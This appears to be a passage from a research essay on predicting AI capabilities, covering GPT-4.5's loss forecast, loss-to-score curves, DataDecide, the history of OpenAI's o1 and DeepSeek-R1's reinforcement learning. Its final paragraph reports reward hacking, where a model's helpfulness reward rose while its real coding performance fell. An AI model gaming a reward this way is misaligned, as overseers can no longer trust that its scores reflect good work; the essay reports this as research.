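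OpenAI's staff and the Journal's sources both describe a long project, repeated technical problems and concern about data. One team member said that for some kinds of data OpenAI was now limited more by data than by compute, whereas research up to GPT-4 had mostly been limited by compute. The Journal's sources said the model fell short of researchers' hopes, while OpenAI's staff said people liked it much more than the staff had expected. Neither account is a neutral judgement of GPT-4.5, because the staff were speaking about their own product in a company video and the Journal's sources were describing unfinished versions of the model.

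Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing general model, and that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers. OpenAI's technical paper first described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", but the company deleted that line within hours. OpenAI later scheduled the model's removal from its developer service for July 2025, less than five months after release.

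OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to check whether GPT-4.5's loss matched its forecast. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a newsletter article, lists the model's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. In the April conversation, the staff described predictable test loss as a defining feature of the GPT series and credited GPT-4.5's better common sense to a small drop in loss. Their comments suggest the loss was roughly what they expected, but they gave no figure.

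### Why a correct loss forecast can disappoint

Suppose the loss did come out as predicted. To know what the model would be good for, OpenAI would also have needed to know how loss translates into ability. One common approach forecasts the loss from compute and then converts the loss to a test score with an S-shaped curve. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a curve of this form:

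score = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score a model gets by guessing, and a is the most the score can rise above b. L₀ is the loss at which the score has made half that rise, and k sets how steep the rise is.

On the invented loss curve from the first section, raising compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss from 2.116 to 2.051. Consider three invented multiple-choice tests with four options each, so b is 25%. All three have an a of 70% and a k of 20, and they differ only in L₀.

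| Invented test | L₀ | Score at 10^25 FLOP | Score at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.30 | 93% | 95% |
| Medium | 2.08 | 48% | 70% |
| Hard | 1.90 | 26% | 28% |

The loss forecast is exactly right in every row. Ten times the compute improves results a lot on the medium test but barely at all on the other two.

The laboratory also can't work out the second step from very small models. At 10^21 FLOP, the model would score 25.002% on the medium test, which is indistinguishable from guessing. OpenAI avoided this difficulty on HumanEval by keeping only problems that its small models sometimes solved.

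Scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on the probability that models place on wrong answers, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies as the source of their unpredictability. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%. The larger model predicts the right answer better, so its loss on that text is lower, but it gets wrong a question that the small model got right.

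A model's usefulness also depends on its price and on what else is available. OpenAI noted in its announcement that GPT-4.5 does not think before it answers, unlike its earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini. Customers could already get better answers from those models on problems that benefit from long reasoning. GPT-4.5 could have delivered exactly the gain that its loss implied and still been a poor purchase. Its reception is therefore weak evidence that pre-training had stopped working, though it shows that OpenAI had found cheaper ways to improve some abilities.

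### How often test scores follow a trend

GPT-4's HumanEval forecast is one success on one test, and OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how scores on 46 tests changed as the loss fell. The tests came from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had trained models on several well-known text collections. In the best case, the relation between loss and score is a straight line after a simple transformation, such as taking the exponential of the loss, and a researcher can extend the line to predict a larger model's score.

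Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%, behaved this way. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups: tests where models got worse as their loss improved, tests where they got better and then worse, tests with very noisy scores, tests with no trend, and tests with breakthroughs, where scores rose along a curve that is hard to extrapolate, such as a steep S.

The 39% is the share of tests that fit one simple form in one collection of models, not the chance that a laboratory's forecast will succeed. Some of the remaining tests might be predictable with a better curve or a finer measure. A test that all the small models fail will look trendless even if larger models would improve on it steadily. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties.

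They also found that scores on the same test can follow different trends in different studies. They compared ten tests used in both Gadre and colleagues' work and DataDecide, and showed three on which the trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in DataDecide because the models' losses were too similar.

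The text researchers use to measure loss also matters. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on a text collection called C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 at CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The order reversed when they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages. OpenAI avoided the problem of memorization by measuring GPT-4's loss on its internal code, but the resulting forecast did not cover loss on other kinds of text.

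### Choosing between two data sets

A laboratory often needs to know only which of two options will do better in a large model, and small models may be enough to determine that even when they can't predict the large model's score. DataDecide tested this for training data. Magnusson and colleagues prepared 25 data recipes, collections of text that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They trained models of 14 sizes on each recipe, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per combination. Training the resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips.

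They averaged scores over ten multiple-choice tests and compared every pair of recipes. A prediction counted as correct if the small-model results favored the recipe with the higher average at 1 billion parameters. Previous studies could rarely check predictions this way, because laboratories train a large model only on the data they choose and never find out how the rejected data would have done.

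Ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models correctly ordered about 80% of pairs. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so about 60 were ordered wrongly, compared with the 150 expected from coin flips. The small and large models both used 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150-million-parameter run took only about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

The mistakes probably fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference. They are therefore less of a concern for a laboratory picking from a wide range of data than for one that has already discarded the bad options and is choosing among similar ones. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of scores between random seeds could be as high as 2 percentage points, so some pairs have no clear winner.

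Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves across several model sizes and extrapolating them. Over this fairly short range of sizes, none chose data better for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size. This is surprising because the trends often crossed, and a ranking at one size cannot predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow. A fitted curve could in principle, but errors in the fit seem to have cancelled that advantage. The scale ladder is still needed to forecast how good the large model will be.

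It is uncertain whether the 80% holds for frontier models. The target model in DataDecide had only about seven times as many parameters as the 150-million-parameter models, and every run used the same ratio of text to parameters. Reflection AI got little signal from its smallest models when it prepared a much larger one, which suggests that laboratories need larger test models as their final runs grow. Data comparisons are also sensitive to the learning rate, and DataDecide set the rate by a formula for each model size instead of tuning it for each data recipe.

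The choice of measure mattered a lot for small models. When Magnusson and colleagues replaced the fraction of correct answers with the probability the model gave to the right answer, they could predict the better recipe more than 80% of the time on several tests, using 0.01% of the target model's compute. These included two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, where the small models' ordinary scores had been nearly useless for ranking recipes. Probability helped for much the same reason as in OpenAI's forecast, which is that a model can become more likely to write a correct program long before it writes one most of the time.

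The same change did not help on two mathematics tests. Whichever measure the researchers used, small models remained nearly useless for predicting which data would give the larger model more correct answers. The small models could predict only which data would make the larger model assign more probability to the right answers, and it is unclear whether that is what a developer should care about.

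## OpenAI's reasoning models: from first signs to o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind it, says he became convinced the method worked in October or November 2023, about ten or eleven months earlier. He and his colleagues had scores on maths tests, the text their models wrote while solving problems, and several years of earlier research, much of which had failed. They had no equivalent of GPT-4's loss curve to extrapolate from.

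Brown gave his date in a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Much of what outsiders know about the early results comes from an October 2024 Sequoia Capital interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI works on test-time compute in a project called GPT-Zero | Unconfirmed rumour |
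| Late 2021 | Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, tells Brown that reasoning may not be so hard to achieve | Brown's memory in 2025 |
| October or November 2023 | Brown becomes convinced that the method works | Brown's memory in 2025 |
| November 2023 | The press reports on an OpenAI project called Q* | Press reports |
| Before the release | The code name Strawberry leaks | The team's memory in 2024 |
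| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases o1-preview | OpenAI's dated post |

### Attempts before 2023

Before turning to language models, Brown had worked on programs that played poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy. He found that letting these programs think before acting helped as much as making their models 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Language models in 2021 answered immediately. Late that year, Brown told Sutskever that pre-training would become unaffordable before it led to superintelligence, unless someone found a general way for language models to reason. He expected this to take a long time. Sutskever agreed that it was necessary but thought it might not be that hard.

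Brown learned later that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem with RL. Latent Space's hosts repeat a rumour that this work was code-named GPT-Zero. In their notes, they date it to 2021, after GPT-3, and describe it as a project on test-time compute, but say that nobody has confirmed this. When one of them suggested that Sutskever's attempt hadn't worked, Brown disagreed. He said it had some success and produced things that later work built on, though it did not lead directly to a reasoning model. Brown knows about this period partly from internal documents, because he joined OpenAI after ChatGPT's release.

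If the rumour is right, OpenAI was trying to use test-time compute about three years before it released o1. This doesn't count as the first internal sign, because nobody has described a result from 2021 that persuaded people the method worked. But it would show how long a promising direction can go without a clear success. Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's leaders kept investing despite the initial setbacks because they believed something in this direction had to work. A lab that funded only projects with good recent results might have stopped.

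Many of the researchers expected to run out of training data before compute, so they were interested in RL and reasoning mainly as ways to learn more from the same data. Brown says the methods were more data-efficient, but also had an effect equivalent to a very large increase in compute.

The difference in goals affects what an experiment can find. A team studying data efficiency might train two models on the same 10,000 problems, allow both the same length of answer, and compare their scores. This would show which model learned more from the problems, but not whether either would improve if it wrote for ten times as long, because the length never changes. Hunter Lightman, who worked on mathematics at OpenAI, recalls Brown asking several times why they didn't just let the model think for longer. Each time they tried it, the model improved.

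Mathematics was a good place to look for such improvements. Brown describes reasoning problems as ones where a correct answer is much easier to recognise than to find. In Sudoku, for example, anyone can quickly check a completed grid, and a solver with more time can try more possibilities. But more time doesn't help someone name the capital of Bhutan if they never learned it. Maths problems with known answers also suit RL, because a program can check the model's answers and reward correct ones automatically.

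OpenAI had people working on mathematics well before o1. One of its teams is called MathGen, according to Alex Wei, a team member who spoke to Scientific American about a later model for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lightman joined OpenAI around spring 2022 and spent most of his time there trying to improve models' maths, partly by building specialised maths systems.

### What the researchers saw

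Lightman's doubts ended when he and his colleagues trained a model with the method that led to o1, after "a bunch of fixes and changes". The model scored higher on their maths tests than any specialised system they had built.

He also noticed a change when he read the model's chains of thought. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong, step back and look for a better approach. The team called this backtracking. Lightman had waited a long time to see it and had begun to think he never would, because a language model only predicts the next token. It can't erase what it has written, so it can recover from a mistake only by writing that it made one and continuing differently.

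A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and it notices and repairs a wrong step with probability r. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole solution is correct is

(p + (1 − p) × r)^n

If a problem takes 20 steps and the model has a p = 95% chance of getting each one right, it solves the problem 36% of the time without repairing any mistakes. This rises to 60% if it repairs half of its mistakes and 82% if it repairs four in five. Repairs take extra text, so a model that can make them benefits from being allowed to write more.

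Brown's account is similar. He and others had discussed how to get a model to backtrack, recognise its mistakes and try different approaches, and had tried a few methods. At some point they decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and these behaviours appeared without anyone designing them. Brown was impressed that they came from "such a clean, scalable approach". Engineers have to improve a specialised system piece by piece, but they could hope to improve this one just by giving it more compute. Brown also thinks the method needed a capable base model and would have achieved almost nothing on GPT-2.

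The exact date of this discovery is uncertain. Brown told Sequoia Capital that he and Lightman probably became convinced at around the same time. Eight months later, he told Latent Space that he was convinced around October or November 2023. He was probably talking about the same results both times, but he didn't say so. He also described the progress as partly gradual, with some "signs of life", more experiments, and then better signs. Brown's date marks when he found the evidence "very conclusive", so the first internal sign, as defined in the first section, could be earlier.

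Neither researcher said how large the model was, how much compute its training took, which tests it did well on or by how much it beat the other systems. The experiment's size relative to o1 is therefore unknown. The team had also changed several things before the method worked, so the experiment was not a controlled test of one change. Beating the specialised systems was still a demanding standard, because the same people had built them to do well at this task.

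A little evidence from the time comes from a panel discussion on AI and mathematics that OpenAI (2023) posted on 9 October 2023. Sutskever, Jakub Pachocki and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI joined the mathematician Terence Tao. Mark Chen, who then led OpenAI's work on multimodal models and reasoning, asked when a language model would help to prove a new theorem or prove one by itself. Selsam expected models to contribute to most future discoveries, but he said that having a model pose the ideas and make the main leaps was "not this generation" and hard to predict. Another OpenAI panelist said he wouldn't bet against progress in deep learning.

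None of them hinted at a breakthrough. This is weak evidence about what they had seen, because they were speaking in public, possibly some time before OpenAI posted the recording, and Selsam was discussing something much harder than o1 would later do. The panel is more useful as a record of the problem the researchers were trying to solve. Tao compared ChatGPT to a nervous undergraduate at the blackboard who talks in a stream of consciousness and doesn't step back to think. He said that if nobody corrected such a student at each step, the mistakes would compound until the student was hopelessly confused. Backtracking addresses this weakness by letting a model correct its own mistakes.

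The press reports about Q* appeared the following month. The o1 team hasn't confirmed in these interviews that the reports were connected to the results Brown remembers, though the timing could suggest it. When a Sequoia Capital host joked that Strawberry was a more relatable name than Q*, Brown went on to talk about how well people had understood o1.

### The argument over scaling

Brown says his colleagues at OpenAI debated how significant the results were, whether the method would generalise beyond the problems it had been tested on, and whether the company was focusing on it too much. OpenAI was smaller in 2023 and had less compute than it later did, so any compute for reasoning had to come from another project. Brown calls the decision "very controversial". Around that time, OpenAI was also preparing to train GPT-4.5, which had its own large derisking runs.

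Reasoning research's strongest competitor at OpenAI was the company's existing method, pre-training followed by post-training. Chen told Latent Space in 2026 that this method seemed so promising that people naturally asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credits Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to start pursuing reasoning seriously. He says it still took "a lot of steering" to get the whole company behind it.

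Lightman puts more weight on the results. He told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI is very empirical and pursues a direction when the data makes sense and the trends line up. The two accounts are compatible if a few leaders funded the work before the evidence was good, then used the evidence to persuade others. But Chen's steering would probably have been unnecessary if the results had been as easy to read as a falling loss curve.

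Brown recalls that one colleague left OpenAI for a competing laboratory after the discovery but before OpenAI announced o1. The researcher later told him that they had thought OpenAI was making too much of the Strawberry models. They changed their mind after the announcement, when their new colleagues saw o1 as a big deal and changed the laboratory's whole research agenda in response.

This story is second-hand, and Brown doesn't name the researcher or say how much of the evidence they had seen. The results may also have improved a lot between the researcher's departure and the announcement. Still, at least one person who worked at OpenAI and knew about the project failed to see its importance, which is good evidence that the early signs were open to interpretation.

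Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who worked on o1 or supported it, speaking after it had succeeded. If o1 had been a disappointment, the departing researcher would now look perceptive, and fewer people would remember the first example of backtracking. It counts in the team's favour that its members volunteer that they had doubts. Ilge Akkaya, the third researcher in the Sequoia Capital interview, says that for the longest time it was not obvious to her that reasoning was the way forward, and Brown says that the best research looks obvious only in retrospect.

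The doubts about generalisation were reasonable, because a method that improved maths scores in 2023 might have been useful for little else. More maths results could not have settled the question. Chen still said in 2026 that RL is hardest to apply directly in subjective fields such as creative writing, where two experts can disagree wildly about the same text.

### The two curves

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), shows how the method scales. Two plots show o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult 15-question exam for high school students that serves as a qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Both use pass@1, the share of problems the model solves with one attempt at each.

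In the first plot, accuracy rises with the compute spent on RL during training. In the second, it rises with the compute o1 uses while answering. Both plots have a logarithmic compute axis, so equal distances along it represent equal multiples of compute. If the trend on such a plot is a straight line, it has the formula

accuracy = A + g × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where C is compute, A is the accuracy at a starting amount C₀, and g is the number of percentage points gained with each tenfold increase. With invented values of A = 40% and g = 20, accuracy reaches 60% at ten times the starting compute and 80% at a hundred times. The second gain is as large as the first but takes ten times as much additional compute. The line would reach 100% at a thousand times the starting compute, so the real curve has to flatten before then.

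The laboratory pays for training compute once, however many questions the model later answers, but it pays for test-time compute with each answer. *o1 a technical primer* describes the original scaling laws as trading training compute for better predictions, and the new ones as trading test-time compute for better decisions.

Experiments with test-time compute are also inexpensive. Researchers can add a point to the test-time curve by letting an existing model write more, provided it has learned to use the extra text, whereas adding a point to the training curve requires training a model for longer. But they have to wait for the answers, and Brown says it is easy to iterate when a model responds instantly and much harder when it takes three hours. Running more tests in parallel only partly helps, because researchers often need the results of one experiment to design the next.

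OpenAI did not say when its researchers discovered either trend. Brown said he himself became convinced in October or November 2023, but he didn't mention the plots in that context. The published plots show o1 itself, so they can't have been the original evidence for scaling up. The researchers may have had similar plots of earlier, smaller models, but they haven't described any.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss before the large run finished, but it published the o1 curves after training the model. It gave no formula for them and didn't claim to have predicted the final score. The curves show that o1 kept improving as compute increased, over the range OpenAI tested, but not that anyone in 2023 could have predicted how good o1 would be.

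### What o1 could do at release

In OpenAI's tests, models trained with the new method did much better at mathematics than GPT-4o. On release day, outsiders could use o1-preview, an early version of o1, but not the full model. The last column gives scores for the full o1, which OpenAI was still making easier to use.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
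| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, majority vote of 64 attempts | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), Elo rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The text of OpenAI's post gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% rather than 9.3% and doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are far below the new models' scores. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on one attempt at a 15-question exam would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. So chance could easily produce a small improvement in a single attempt, but it could hardly explain a rise from 9% to 74%, especially in an average over many attempts.

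The voting results also help separate two possible causes of the improvement, extra computation at test time and RL training. GPT-4o gained only about four points when it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, so extra computation alone wasn't enough. o1-preview did much better with one attempt, so RL had taught it something that repeated attempts could not provide. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI doesn't report how much text each model wrote.

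Making many attempts helps more when the model has a good way to choose among them. On AIME, o1 reached 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 of its attempts. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 solutions per problem. It scored 213 points using tests and a scoring function to select its submissions, whereas random selection would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, which the real contest doesn't allow, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. This fits Brown's point about recognising answers, since the model could often produce a good solution but needed help to identify it.

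The results also partly answered the doubts about generalisation. From o1-preview to o1, the AIME score rose by 30 points but the GPQA Diamond score rose by less than five, and with majority voting the GPQA scores were practically equal. o1 did better than GPT-4o in 54 of 57 subject categories on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When people compared o1-preview's answers with GPT-4o's, they preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some language tasks. Lightman said o1 was already better than him at mathematics but not at software engineering.

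Brown recalled a debate within OpenAI about whether people would be impressed by o1's maths or disappointed that it wasn't better at everything. He also wondered whether they would recognise the significance of the curves, and was surprised that so many did. In June 2025 he cited Deep Research, an OpenAI product that investigates a subject and writes a report, as evidence that the method also worked where answers were hard to check. OpenAI did not have that evidence when it had to decide whether to scale the method.

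### Warning before the release

The lead time for o1 is about nine and a half to eleven and a half months, depending on whether it is counted from the end of November or the beginning of October 2023. Counting from the earlier signs of life would make it longer, but those signs are undated. The decision to scale is also undated. Brown says only that OpenAI invested heavily once it recognised the significance of those signs.

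OpenAI announced o1 and released o1-preview on the same day, so the public had no official advance notice. Outsiders had already learned the name Strawberry, though, and many assumed it referred to a popular question that language models got wrong: how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". OpenAI's staff feared that the question came from an internal leak. According to Lightman, the team needed a code name and took it from a box of strawberries that someone was eating at the time. Outsiders could learn from the leaked name that a project existed, but not how well the method worked or how it scaled.

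Other laboratories caught up quickly after o1-preview became public. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, but that the technique spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months. He also expected rapid early gains, because researchers can often find easy improvements in compute, data and algorithms when a technique is new. OpenAI released o3, a stronger reasoning model, in April 2025.

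Competitors managed this even though OpenAI had hidden the raw chains of thought, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The competitors may already have been working on similar methods. But the release also gave them public proof that the approach worked and improved with more compute, which OpenAI's own researchers had lacked in 2023. That proof was enough for the laboratory in Brown's story to change its research agenda.

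## DeepSeek-R1: a method that failed on small models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. It also published its training method and described experiments that had failed. Early on, its researchers tried reinforcement learning on two small models, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME, the maths exam OpenAI had used to demonstrate o1. Reinforcement learning later raised a much larger model's score on the 2024 exam from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a laboratory that trusted the small runs would have dropped a method that worked on a larger model.

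Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *DeepSeek-R1*. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. Its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), gives the cost of training.

### How R1-Zero learned

Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero using RL alone. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

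Laboratories usually train a base model on examples of good answers before RL. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it thought human examples could hold the model back. When people write solutions, they often leave out the moments when they checked a step or changed their minds, so a model that imitates them may not learn to do either.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

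1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer by a fixed rule, such as comparing it with the known solution or running code on tests, and gives it a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The third step uses the formula

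A = (r − mean) / std

where r is an answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The result, A, is the answer's advantage.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get only +0.58, so a right answer changes the model more on a hard question than on an easy one. If all four are wrong, all four get the average reward and the model learns nothing from them.

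GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. In a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

The usual alternative, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second model to predict the final reward from a partial answer. The second model is often as large as the first, and its task is especially hard when the first model may later reverse what it has written. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but nearly matched GRPO once the researchers tuned that setting. As with the optimizers in the first section, an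 untuned baseline would have made the new method's advantage look much larger than it was.

### What changed during training

R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. On the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems sorted by difficulty, its accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% over roughly 10,000 training steps.

The model's answers also grew longer during training. Three experts drew up a list of words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and the model used them five to seven times as often by the end of training. Some of that increase may come from the longer answers, which contain more words of every kind. The word "wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000, so a short test run would have missed the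 change, whatever the model's size.

This resembles the backtracking that OpenAI's researchers noticed in 2023, but counting words is weak evidence of how the model solves problems. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, cautioned in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models.

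R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed Chinese and English and followed instructions poorly. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model with both example answers and RL. R1 scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero. Its score on AIME 2024 was 79.8%, only two points higher than R1-Zero's, so RL alone had been enough for nearly all of the mathematical performance.

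The training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base runs to July 2024, after the 2024 exam. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but acknowledges that it could not catch paraphrases. R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 exam, held after R1's release, so memorised answers probably explain little of the 2024 result.

### The runs that failed

DeepSeek's first RL runs used two base models, one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. According to Guo and colleagues, both "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on AIME, their main test during development. The models wrote longer answers, but the text became repetitive and the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

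The researchers then tried models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and saw substantial gains. The DeepSeek-AI Team says it felt confident scaling up to the full-sized model because of promising results on a 30-billion-parameter model, probably the 32-billion one.

So DeepSeek did test the method successfully on a smaller model before the final run, once it found one large enough. That model had about 5% as many parameters as the final model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, but needed nearly as much computation per token, because it used all 32 billion of its parameters for each token and DeepSeek-V3-Base used 37 billion.

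Guo and colleagues conclude that RL's success depends strongly on the base model's capacity. They advise other researchers to use large enough models when testing whether RL works without example answers. They don't report the small models' scores or how long the failed runs lasted, so outsiders can't judge how thorough those tests were.

### How a small test can reject a good method

GRPO needs a mixture of right and wrong answers, and a weak model may produce almost no right ones. If a model solves a question with probability p and writes 16 independent answers, the chance of getting a mixture is

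1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

The table applies this to steps of 32 equally hard questions.

| Chance of solving a question | Questions with mixed results | Useful questions per step |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 93% | 30 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |

The weakest model would learn from correct answers about once every two steps and would use nearly all of its compute on attempts from which it learns nothing. It might eventually improve, but a short experiment would end before the improvement was noticeable.

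This may not be what happened at DeepSeek, because its models trained on older competition problems rather than the 2024 exam, and the small ones may have solved plenty of those. The repetitive answers suggest instead that the small models couldn't do anything useful with the extra text. In the previous section's calculation, a model that repairs none of its mistakes gains nothing from writing more.

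This fits Noam Brown's view that o1's method needed a capable base model. He told Latent Space that a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without playing any better. He recalled that people had tried chains of thought on very small models and seen almost no benefit, while larger models did improve. But he had not measured whether the benefit appears suddenly or gradually.

If Brown is right, RL on long chains of thought could fail on one generation of base models and succeed on the next with no change to the method. The podcast's hosts suggest that OpenAI could not have gone straight from GPT-3 to o1, though they note that nobody has tested this.

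The choice of test also matters, because AIME is so hard that a small model could get much better at ordinary maths without scoring noticeably higher. An easier test, or the probability the model assigns to the right answer, might have shown progress sooner. DeepSeek compared GRPO and PPO on MATH, which is easier, and got a clear result with a 16-billion-parameter model. A model of that size could therefore help choose between algorithms, even though DeepSeek had failed to raise the AIME score of a model that size.

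### Size and pre-training

DeepSeek also reports a small model on which RL seems to have worked. The researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a math model from Alibaba's Qwen family, for about 10,000 steps. After training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Qwen's instruction-following version of the same model scored 7.9% and 4.6%, and GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the 2024 exam.

| Base model | Parameters | AIME 2024 after RL |
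|---|---|---|
| Early test model | 7 billion | no meaningful gain |
| Early test model, mixture-of-experts | 16 billion | no meaningful gain |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, mixture-of-experts | 671 billion | 77.9% |

The comparison with Qwen's version doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because that model had also had further training of a different kind. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o after RL, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed minimum size between 16 and 32 billion parameters.

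One likely explanation is pre-training. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on text that included a large amount of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this exposure lets the model generate plausible solutions, which RL can then identify and reinforce.

DeepSeek may also have become better at RL by the time it succeeded. The failed runs took place in the first phase of development, and the researchers later refined GRPO. The paper credits one of them, Zhibin Gou, with proposing a looser limit on the size of updates, which improved GRPO's performance. The early models might have improved with the final method. DeepSeek could have tested this by retraining the same two models, but Guo and colleagues describe no such experiment. The later successes therefore show that a strong base model helps, but not how much of the early failure was due to size.

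### Small models that learn from a large one

Small models did much better when they learned from R1's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek collected 800,000 examples, mostly of R1-style reasoning, and trained several smaller models to imitate them, without RL. For comparison, it trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems.

| Test, one attempt | 32B model, RL | 32B model, distillation |
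|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test and took far less computation to train, because it could copy successful reasoning instead of finding it by trial and error. The RL-trained model performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Qwen's own reasoning model of the same size, so it was a reasonable baseline.

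The results for even smaller models qualify Brown's argument. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. Models of this size can evidently use long chains of thought after training on enough examples, but DeepSeek's early models had failed to discover useful ones on their own. Size still limited the distilled models in other ways. On GPQA Diamond, which also requires scientific knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%, well below GPT-4o's 49.9%.

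Distillation requires a working reasoning model to supply the examples, so a lab testing reasoning for the first time couldn't have used it to avoid a misleading failure. A lab can use distillation once it has such a model, or once a competitor releases one that it is allowed to copy.

### Process rewards and tree search

DeepSeek also tried two methods that were more elaborate, and abandoned both. The first was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer. In principle, these scores show where the model went wrong. But the researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels weren't reliable enough, and human labels took too much work to collect at scale.

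Using a learned scorer also risks reward hacking, in which the model finds answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek saw this with a different reward model, meant to measure helpfulness. Over about 700 training steps, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Researchers who watched only the reward would have thought the experiment was going well. R1-Zero avoided most of this risk because simple rules checked its answers.

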